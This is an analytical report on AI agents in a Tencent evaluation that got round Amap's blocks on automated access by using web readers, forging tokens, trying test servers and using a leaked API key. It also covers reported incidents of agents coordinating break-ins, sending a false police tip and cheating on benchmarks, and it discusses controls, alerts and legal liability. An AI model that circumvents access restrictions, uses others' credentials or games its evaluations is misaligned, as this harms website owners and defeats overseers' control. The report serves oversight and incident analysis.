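| Trying test servers | Would block it, if the list named exact addresses | Would see only the traffic to urlquery | Would forbid it clearly |
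| Sending results to temporary inboxes | Would block it | Might miss it, since there were few inboxes | Might not cover it |
| Asking the researchers' service for help | Would block it | Would probably miss about ten messages | Might not cover it |

The list does best, mainly because so much of the visible activity passed through urlquery. Blocking that service would have stopped nearly everything in the scan records. But the agents might then have tried other routes, as they did when Amap refused them, so the table probably overstates the list's effectiveness a little. A loosely written list would also leave gaps. One that permitted every Alibaba address, for instance, could let an agent reach the test servers directly.

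An alert set at 100 urlquery submissions a day would have gone off on 30 September, four days before the peak, because the public records contain 144 Amap scans for that day. Tencent could have counted submissions as the Swarmchasers did to find the fleet, but with better data, since private scans were visible at its proxy as well as public ones. Staff would still have had to inspect the submissions to find the serious ones, because a harmless page check and a program with a leaked key would both have appeared as traffic to urlquery.

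An alert also needs someone to respond to it. The busiest day fell during the National Day holiday, and the fleet continued for four days after a public report had named Tencent. It isn't known whether Tencent had no alert, nobody was at work to read it, or staff read it and thought the traffic was acceptable. An automatic limit would have depended less on who was working over the holiday. On 4 October the agents made 1,810 scans for 213 places. With one run per place and a limit of three submissions per run, the total would have been at most 639.

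Instructions are the easiest control to add and the least reliable. If the system prompt had a rule about public data, as the researchers suspected, it did not stop one agent from using a leaked key. A rule that mentioned keys would have been harder to misread. Telling an agent that "no answer found" is an acceptable result might help as much as any prohibition, since it gives the agent a legitimate way to finish.

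Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, who co-wrote the report, told 岳 that this sort of behaviour is common to such agents and will keep happening. If he's right, Tencent could not rely on finding a better-behaved model to test, and the purpose of an evaluation is to test unfamiliar models anyway. A control in the network works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Eicher and his colleagues predict that operators will find it harder to restrain their models as capabilities grow. The weak points of a permitted list would be approved sites that can fetch pages from elsewhere, such as translation services and archives, which a more capable agent would be more likely to find.

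### What a tight list would cost

Tencent was testing how well models find answers on the open web, which includes deciding where to look. A short list of approved sites makes much of that decision for the model. A model that can reach only Amap, a search engine and an encyclopedia does not have to work out that a map service would show which zoo gate is busiest. Its score would be a less reliable guide to how well it would do for a real user, who has no such list.

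A long list keeps more of the test's difficulty, but it takes more work to maintain and is more likely to include a site that can relay requests. The operator would also have to guess which sites a good researcher might use. A model that found the right answer on a site the operator hadn't thought of would fail, so its score would understate its ability.

The operator could keep the agents from reaching outside websites by saving a large collection of pages beforehand and letting them search only that. Every model would then see the same pages, which makes the comparison fairer. But the copies go out of date, and pages that depend on a live browser, like Amap's, are hard to store. The operator would also need permission to collect the pages, so the people preparing the test would have to deal with access instead of the agents.

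Simon Willison, whom 钛媒体's second article cites, says that laboratories running agents on the internet should review what their sandboxes can reach and design evaluations that the open web cannot contaminate so easily. The fleet's test also had this contamination problem once its agents could find the preliminary report and the researchers' offer of help. A restricted list would therefore have protected the test results as well as other people's websites.

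The questions are probably the easiest part of the test to change, but the same article leaves them out when it argues that an evaluator can control only the sandbox and its exit, not the model. Tencent could check before a test whether a site admits programs, and drop the question or arrange access if it does not. It would lose some usefully exact questions about zoo gates, but could still set difficult searches on sites that admit programs. Alternatively, Tencent could keep a few questions with no permitted route to an answer and score the model on whether it stops. Those questions would need a tightly controlled network, since Tencent would expect some models not to stop.

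### What Tencent has left undisclosed

The announcement does not specify whether the new controls cover only this evaluation team, everything that runs in hysandbox, or all of Tencent's internal agents. The team's project had reportedly ended already, so controls limited to the team would protect nobody until it ran another test. Hysandbox also seems to have been used for other work.

Tencent also gave no date for completing the changes and did not say what would trigger an alert or stop a run. It did not mention the company whose leaked key an agent had used, or urlquery, whose browser had been used for much of the work. Telling the key's owner would have been useful and would have required no new technology.

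Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the measures worked. Amap scans from Tencent Cloud could stop appearing on urlquery because the controls improved, because the project ended, or because an agent switched to private scans. Tencent could give more convincing evidence, without revealing its questions, by publishing a description of the controls and the number of requests they blocked in a later test.

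Tencent does not appear to have added anything to its statement in November or early December. The Hunyuan team had an opportunity on 21 November, when its members, including Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, answered users' questions on Reddit for two hours. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports answers about the size of Hy4, its tendency to overthink, the team's use of better training data and varied internal evaluations to improve its models, and why it had not published results on some common benchmarks. The article does not mention the agents on Amap. If Tencent's account is correct, Hunyuan had not run them and may have had little to add, but no other team at Tencent has publicly taken responsibility for the test.

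## How the case compares with other incidents and with controlled tests

Eicher and colleagues do not think the problem is unique to Tencent, and by October 2026 several American AI companies had reported worse incidents. These incidents help show which features of the Amap case are common and which are unusual, but not how often agents break rules to finish a task. To measure that, researchers run controlled tests, giving many models the same tasks and checking every run.

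### The American cases

The closest parallel is the OpenAI activity that had led researchers to search urlquery. Over several months, OpenAI models working on internal training and evaluation tasks reached public websites in ways the company says it did not authorise. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, dates the start of this activity to June 2026. Cable and colleagues found some of the agents' searches for obscure facts on urlquery, and other researchers found the agents' messages on wikis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says the agents were taking a web research benchmark and used public wikis to help one another.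 Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that the agents used more than ten other websites, but says the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

The fullest account of the July break-in at Hugging Face is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. They were trying to trick the program that scored their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

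Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, was running a hacking exercise against a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies.

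Anthropic said in July that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations' systems, also during hacking exercises, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

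| Case | Who found it | Did the agents coordinate? | What they reached | Known harm | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on urlquery and wikis | Outside researchers made it public; OpenAI already knew about the wiki | Yes, on the wikis | Public websites | Thousands of unwanted posts | Admitted it had not disclosed the wiki incident; promised rules for reporting such cases |
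| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it first | Yes, about 1,200 agents | Hugging Face's servers | A break-in lasting several days | Confirmed its role; let outside investigators read transcripts |
| Anthropic's October report | Anthropic | None reported | Real websites, some of them government sites | Minimal, according to Anthropic; one false police tip | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |
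| Google's Gemini | Apparently Irregular; the Wall Street Journal made it public | None reported | Three companies' systems | Unauthorised access | Contacted the companies; worked with Irregular on changes to its tests |
| Agents on Tencent Cloud | The Swarmchasers | No evidence found | Some Amap data, mostly through stored copies | Small; use of other companies' services and one leaked key | Acknowledged it; promised stronger controls |

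### What the cases have in common

All five cases happened during tests, training or a company's internal use, so the developers' customers were not involved. In most of them, the agent could not finish its task in the intended way. The agents at Hugging Face had impossible tasks, Claude ran into restrictions, and Amap turned programs away. The exception is Gemini, which seems to have been trying to do exactly what the exercise required, but to the wrong company.

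Tencent's agents and OpenAI's agents on the wikis were both working on hard factual questions on the live web, while the break-ins at Hugging Face and by Gemini came from hacking exercises. The mistakes behind the cases also differed. Irregular had not meant Gemini to be online at all, so closing the connection would have prevented Gemini's break-ins. Tencent's agents and OpenAI's web research benchmark both needed the web. An operator running that kind of test has to decide what an agent may do online, which is harder than cutting off its access.

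Three of the cases involve credentials left in public. Agents found working ones for Hugging Face on the internet, Gemini used some from a public code repository in two of its three break-ins, and an agent working on a Chinese park used another company's Amap key. The agents did much the same thing each time, but the results were very different. The Amap key gave access only to ordinary details of a park, while the credentials Gemini used let it into protected systems. The harm in the Tencent case was therefore low partly because of luck, since nothing suggests that the agent chose the key because it was harmless.

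In another October case, as in Tencent's, the agents tried to get into a website that did not belong to the evaluator. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The agents were part of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether models behave as their developers intend, and the events involved a company called Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI reported that the agents had accessed no private data. Alibaba has published nothing comparable about Amap.

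The public cases are probably a small share of the total. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What was different about the fleet

Eicher and colleagues write that previous rogue agent incidents "all involved swarms", but they link only to OpenAI's two cases. The accounts of Google's break-ins describe no coordination. The fleet also lacked coordination, as far as the scan records show, but this was unusual because so many of its agents were working on similar questions in parallel.

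The Hugging Face case suggests what coordination would have looked like. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board and exchanged over 1,000 messages. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The investigators think even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached the group's results alone.

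OpenAI also gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that included its agents' reasoning. The transcripts showed agents recognising that the attack was out of scope and unethical before joining it anyway. They also corrected the usual account that the agents broke in to steal solutions, which OpenAI had first suggested and The Decoder had reported in July. Outsiders have no such transcripts for the Amap runs, so they can't tell whether the agent with the leaked key knew it shouldn't use the key.

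The Straits Times calls the fleet's actions less egregious than the Hugging Face hack and the false police tip. This is clearly right about Hugging Face. The comparison with the tip is closer, since the tip was marked as spam and did little damage, but it sent the police a false statement about a murder. The worst that the agents on Amap are known to have done is use another company's account to look up a park. However, they were more persistent than Gemini, which stopped when it understood where it was. The fleet ranks much higher for persistence than for harm.

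Outsiders exposed the Tencent case, as they had OpenAI's activity on the wiki, but they were unusually quick this time. The Swarmchasers published six days after the first batch of scans. Anthropic's July cases went unnoticed for longer. Neither the company nor the three organisations noticed them at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, and Anthropic found them only when it reviewed old runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

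### How the companies responded

None of the companies was especially forthcoming, although Anthropic searched its own records. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, about four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept them quiet for months. That may slightly overstate how long Google knew, because Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Tencent acknowledged its agents 18 days after the first batch of scans, sooner than Google did, though the Swarmchasers had already published most of the facts.

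The American companies have described specific changes, while Tencent made only a general commitment. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

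These measures do different things. Anthropic's suspension would have ended a test like Tencent's. OpenAI's rule about training might not have affected it if, as Tencent says, the agents were being evaluated rather than trained. A mechanism for stopping runs quickly would have been more useful once the preliminary report was out, though Tencent may already have had such a mechanism and decided not to use it.

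The cases also differ in the access given to outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information and the investigators did not examine its planned fixes. Tencent has published only the conclusions of an internal review. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Amap case might not be serious enough for an in-depth investigation, but a short log entry would resolve several questions that the Swarmchasers could not.

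The Straits Times was right to hedge its claim that Tencent's acknowledgement was a first for a major Chinese company. Other Chinese companies may have kept similar incidents private, and a company's researchers could have described one in a technical paper without an official statement. The acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese agents had previously behaved better or worse than American ones. Eicher and colleagues make the narrower point that the earlier public cases attributed to a particular AI developer had involved American companies.

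ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a new unit for the safety of AI models and agents in the same week as Tencent's statement. There is no evidence that it was reacting to the agents on Tencent Cloud. Two months earlier, it had reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). That department grew out of a data team, and most of the work TechNode lists concerns training data rather than the behaviour of agents. It is unclear whether the new unit is connected to the department.

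### How often agents break rules in tests

Incidents come to light because something went wrong, so they rarely show how many runs went well. A test supplies this missing denominator.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an agent can do this by tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

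Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These must be percentages of runs, averaged over the scenarios, and not percentages of scenarios as Faisal describes them, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is only a fifth of one. Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

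The Chinese models did fairly badly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, places open-weight models from Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu, which makes GLM) and Moonshot among the worst. The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. But one of the four was from Nvidia, an American company, and two closed American models did worse than all of them. The developer's country is a poor guide to how a model will score, and even the developer is not a very good one, since Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%.

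GLM's code was one of the two closest matches to the fleet's. In a separate test, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating and had violated instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). This does little to identify the fleet's model, because many other models cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Most of them would not admit it when asked, which is another reason to be cautious about what the agents told the Swarmchasers.

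Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), from the security company Dreadnode, is the most useful experiment for judging Tencent's options. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of successful runs. A second set of instructions told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. As the instructions became stricter, the study's overall measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

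Clear instructions would therefore probably have helped Tencent a good deal, but eight models still cheated under the strictest version. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Instructions that rule out mild workarounds could therefore mean that a higher proportion of the remaining ones are serious. Kouremetis found more cheating with the instructions in four models, but each model had only 23 runs under each version, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

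### Why the rates do not apply directly to the fleet

Nobody outside Tencent knows which models the fleet used or what instructions they were given. Gray Swan's results differ almost eightyfold between models, and Kouremetis found a large effect from instructions alone. Applying any one of these rates to the fleet would therefore be little better than guessing.

The tasks also differ. Test designers often include a shortcut to see whether an agent will take it. Tencent's questions may have had no planned shortcut, which would tend to lower the rate. But Amap's refusals left many agents with no permitted way to answer, which would tend to raise the rate, as impossible tasks apparently did for the OpenAI agents.

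Researchers also define cheating differently. Kouremetis mentions earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, far below the 37.1% in the new study. The definition would matter even more for the fleet. Using a leaked key would almost certainly count as cheating, but reading Amap through a translation site might not. A narrow definition might cover only the few runs that used keys, tried test servers or tampered with tokens, while a broad one would cover nearly every run that appeared on urlquery.

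Some tests on the live web come closer to the fleet's situation. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, gives 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The site is a weak source, and it says that everything happened in a controlled environment, which is hard to reconcile with Muncaster's account. Anthropic's July review found access to three organisations in more than 141,000 runs, a far lower rate. But the review covered break-ins, not every kind of workaround, and many of those runs may have had no internet access.

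The agents scanned 213 places on 4 October, but the rate of cheating can't be calculated without the total number of runs, which Tencent has not published. If each place had one run and any use of urlquery counted as cheating, a model that cheated in 62.8% of runs would have scanned 213 places after about 340 runs, while one that cheated in 0.8% would have needed about 27,000. Tencent could show which figure is closer to the truth by publishing the number of runs, as Anthropic did, without revealing any of its questions.

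## Which rules the agents may have broken

Chinese courts have decided disputes over publicly visible data like Amap's mainly by looking at how a company obtained the data, what it did with the data, and how much the other company lost. Some of the agents' methods are hard to defend, but the agents obtained very little data, and Tencent has no known commercial use for it.

### Amap's terms

Amap's conditions for programs are clearest for its data service. According to its developer documentation, Amap asks developers to register before they apply for an API key, and it limits the number of requests. The agent that used another company's leaked key skipped registering and applying for a key.

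A contract claim against the agents' operator would still be difficult, because the contract for that key is between Amap and the company that registered it. Amap could more easily bring a claim against that company under the agreement for exposing the key. The company might also have a claim against the operator, but it probably lost very little.

Contract law is even less useful for the public website. People can read a place's page without an account, and nothing suggests that any agent had one. A website's terms bind a visitor only if the visitor has accepted them in some way, and it is doubtful that a program that received only a refusal notice did so. Still, an operator whose agents were repeatedly refused could hardly argue that Amap welcomed automated visits.

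### The data clause in China's competition law

China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect on 15 October 2025, almost a year before the first batch of scans. Article 13 now prohibits a business from obtaining or using another business's data by improper means. The table applies the elements of this prohibition to the agents.

| Element of the clause | For a breach | Against a breach |
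|---|---|---|
| Data another business "lawfully holds" | Amap works out entrance shares from its own users' journeys | Anyone can view the figures |
| "Obtaining or using" the data | Five runs retrieved entrance shares; another retrieved details of a park | Most attempts returned nothing useful |
| Fraud, coercion, "circumventing or destroying technical management measures", or other improper means | Attempts to forge security tokens; a leaked key | The forgeries failed; the entrance shares came through a web reader |
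| Harm to the other business | Tencent is a direct rival and has its own map service | Negligible traffic and no known commercial use |
| Disruption of market competition | Other AI developers might copy the practice | A test of isolated facts takes no users from Amap |

Alibaba's main difficulty would be that the worst methods were mostly not the ones that obtained data. Forging a token is an obvious attempt to circumvent a technical measure, but the clause covers obtaining or using data, and the agents obtained none with forged tokens. The web reader did return data, but an agent that used it did not have to defeat any check itself.

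Alibaba could argue that using the reader was circumvention too. The verb in the Chinese text, 避开, means to avoid, and the clause lists it separately from destroying a measure. An agent that turns to a web reader because Amap has refused it fits that description fairly well, but one that used the reader from the start, as many browsing agents do, fits it less well. The use of the leaked key is easier to classify, since using someone else's credentials would probably count as improper even if the agent had defeated no technical measure.

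The harm would be harder to prove, because five sets of entrance percentages are trivial compared with the material in a dispute between two video apps, which the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) discusses in a guide to the clause. In that dispute, 50,392 videos on one app matched videos on the other and still contained the other app's proprietary code. The two apps also had 127 identical user comments, down to the punctuation.

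Criminal liability seems unlikely. China's Criminal Law punishes people who obtain data by intruding into computer systems, but only in serious cases, and no published evidence shows that the agents entered Alibaba's internal systems.

### Amap's own lawsuit over public data

Amap appears to have already won a case about data that anyone could see. Su and Zhu (2024), in *“拥堵延时指数”被他人擅自抓取盈利,法院判赔1200万!*, report that on 28 June 2024 a district court in Beijing ordered an unnamed information company to pay an unnamed map operator 12 million yuan. *Beijing Chaoyang Court Rules Unfair Competition in Navigation Data Scraping*, by Java Architect Essentials, identifies the plaintiffs as two Gaode companies (Gaode is Amap's Chinese name) and the defendant as Wande Information Technology, a financial software company in Shanghai. This is a programming blog's summary of a post from a court-related WeChat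 account, so it is weaker evidence for the names than a judgment, but its details match Su and Zhu's account.

The case concerned the *congestion delay index*, which compares the time a journey takes with the time it would take on clear roads. The map operator calculated it for more than 100 cities from map data, users' journeys and live traffic information. From 2015 to 2023, the defendant collected the index using disguised network addresses and false browser identifiers, then included it in software it sold. The plaintiffs asked for more than 48 million yuan.

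The defendant argued that the data were public and that it had collected them by hand. It also said that it was not competing with the plaintiffs, because their products and customers were different, and that it had acted without malice. The court rejected the defence and found that the defendant had breached Article 2 of the competition law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. It awarded damages and ordered the defendant to publish a statement to repair the harm to the plaintiffs' reputation. Java Architect Essentials gives the total as 12.5 million yuan, including legal costs.

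An entrance share is a similar kind of data, because Amap also derives it from users' journeys and shows it to the public. Some of the agents' programs tried to pass as real browsers, much as the defendant's did. Tencent would also find it harder than a financial software company to deny that it competes with Amap.

But the defendant in the congestion case had copied the index for about eight years and sold it. The agents were active for 11 days, and as far as anyone knows Tencent used the answers only to grade models. Alibaba could reply that testing models is part of developing commercial products, and Tencent is building assistants that need local information. But Tencent would still benefit much less directly than if it had sold the data, so the award in the congestion case is a poor guide to what Alibaba could win.

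### Dianping v. Baidu and later cases

In the congestion case, the defendant had disguised its requests and sold the data. In *Dianping v. Baidu*, a court considered the commercial use of data collected without breaking any technical barrier. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, copied users' reviews of restaurants and other businesses from the review site Dianping and displayed them in its own map and question-and-answer services. Its crawler followed Dianping's robots file, in which a website lists what programs may fetch.

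A Shanghai court nevertheless found unfair competition in 2016 and awarded Dianping's owner, Hantao, 3 million yuan plus costs. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that Hantao's effort in building up the reviews was a key part of the court's reasoning. People who could read the reviews on Baidu had less reason to visit Dianping.

The agents' case is nearly the reverse, because they tried hard to get round Amap's checks but Tencent did not offer the results to anyone as a replacement for Amap. That difference would have mattered under guidelines that Beijing's High People's Court issued in April 2016. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidelines allowed a court to find unfair competition if the information gave the plaintiff a business advantage and the defendant's use gave people an effective alternative to the original website. The plaintiff did not have to own the information. Entrance shares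 probably give Amap a small advantage, but a private test gives the public no alternative to Amap.

The new data clause does not separately require substitution, so how the data was collected may now matter more. Alibaba would still have to show harm, and one of the easiest ways to do that is to show that a product draws users away.

Recent cases also tend to involve large collections or commercial products. In August 2025, China's Supreme People's Court issued six *guiding cases* on data, decisions that lower courts are expected to follow. CMS's *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* notes that they were the first on data rights and cover unfair competition and unauthorised data collection. A month earlier, a court in Nanjing awarded Alibaba's shopping platforms 30 million yuan over a data-scraping plugin, according to MLex's *Taobao, Tmall win landmark China case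 with $4.1 million judgment* (2025). Alibaba's companies are evidently willing to sue over scraping when enough money is involved.

### The guidelines for AI agents

None of these court cases involved an agent that chose its own method, but Chinese guidelines from 1 December 2025 address agents directly. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that under these guidelines, issued by the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, agents must not get round other apps' verification by simulating user behaviour.

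The committee is a standards body and its guidelines are not law, so a company does not commit an offence merely by ignoring them. But the guidelines could still affect a lawsuit. In a 2022 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court allowed courts to consult the rules and technical standards of industry bodies when deciding whether a company has breached business ethics (何, 张 and colleagues, *新《反不正当竞争法司法解释》亮点快评*, 2022). It also told them to consider the company's state of mind and the effects on consumers, competition and the public.

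The agents' attempts to produce valid security tokens come close to what the guidelines forbid, although the guidelines refer to apps and the agents were mostly trying to read web pages. Requesting a page through a translation site is less close, since the agent does not pretend to be an Amap user. Using a leaked key is probably more serious, but it does not involve simulating a user's behaviour either.

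The guidelines also describe a future system of *dual authorisation*, in which both the user and the app would have to permit what an agent does. A reliable version will take time to build, according to the guidelines. The agents on Amap had neither permission, because Amap had refused them and they were not acting for a person with an Amap account.

### Tencent and Alibaba on the other side

The guidelines came out on the same day as the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that brought the issue to public attention. ByteDance had built an agent, the Doubao phone assistant, into the phone. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in other apps as if it were the phone's owner, using a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system software.

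Users soon reported that Tencent's WeChat was logging them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant and that its security controls might have been triggered. Li and colleagues report that ByteDance denied any malicious hacking and said the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and did not make payments.

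Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment service Alipay blocked the phone, as Tencent did. Some people in China saw a real security risk, because a bank could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. Others thought the large platforms were protecting their traffic and data from a competitor, and both explanations could be true.

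Ten months later, Tencent's own test was sending agents to a site whose operator did not want them. ByteDance arguably had the better excuse, since each Doubao user had chosen the assistant and was entitled to use the account it operated. Sacks describes an argument that an assistant should need only the user's instruction, not the app's permission. Even if regulators accepted this, it would not help Tencent much, because no Amap user had asked its agents to do anything. But the Doubao assistant could see private messages and bank balances, while the agents on Amap were looking for figures that Amap publishes.

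Amap has a platform for AI agents, and Sacks notes that it supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Tencent might therefore have been able to arrange permitted access for its test, but it is unclear whether Amap supplies entrance shares that way.

China's rules for agents were still in dispute when Sacks wrote in March 2026. People in the industry had told her that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding whether to intervene. A financial technology alliance had published recommendations for agents in finance, and some scholars wanted binding rules for risky actions such as payments. Such rules would protect users' money and personal data, but might not cover an agent reading public map pages for a test.

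DigiChina's *Lexicon* lists Tencent and Alibaba among more than 20 companies that worked with a Chinese research academy in March 2025 on a standard for software engineering agents. The standard focused on how to develop these agents, so it offers little guidance on which websites an agent may enter.

### Who could be answerable

Apparently nobody at Tencent told an agent to use a leaked key or try a test server. A company would still be responsible for those acts, because competition law applies to businesses and an agent is not one. A court would have to decide which company to attribute them to.

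The evaluator is the obvious candidate because it chose the questions, supplied the tools, decided what the sandbox could reach and received the results. Sacks cites the legal scholar Wang Yuan, who argues that autonomous agents can make it impossible for a company to determine why it is collecting personal information. The evaluator, by contrast, knew what information it wanted but had not specified how to get it.

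Tencent could point out that the workarounds were unintended, which might reduce its blame because state of mind is one of the factors in the 2022 interpretation. The defendant in the congestion case denied malice and still lost, but that company had been copying data for years, and its management almost certainly knew. Tencent's position is better for the first days of the Amap activity. It is weaker after 4 October, by which time the preliminary report had publicly described the behaviour, although nobody outside Tencent knows when the evaluators read it.

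The model's developer had less control over this test. If Tencent downloaded an open-weight model, the developer may not have known about the test. A claim against the developer would be more plausible if the developer had promised that the model would respect access restrictions, or had trained it in a way that rewarded workarounds. Outsiders can't check either possibility without knowing which models Tencent used.

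A cloud host doesn't normally choose what its customers run, and expecting it to inspect every program would be unreasonable. Its responsibility grows once someone reports specific misuse. Here the host and the evaluator both belong to Tencent, so the distinction between host and customer matters less than it would with an outside customer. Alibaba might still have to work out which Tencent legal entity ran the test before it could sue.

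The web reader's operator may have done more than the agents to get past Amap's protection. But it offers a general service and had no obvious reason to know why someone wanted a page about a zoo. Suing it might close one route to the data, though other web readers and translation sites would still offer similar routes.

No complaint, lawsuit or official inquiry over the agents is publicly known. Alibaba has declined to comment, and it could have complained privately to Tencent or a regulator. A lawsuit would probably cost Alibaba more than it recovered and might force it to disclose how its defences work. Alibaba also develops its own AI agents, so a broad ruling against automated access could later restrict what those agents may do on other companies' websites.
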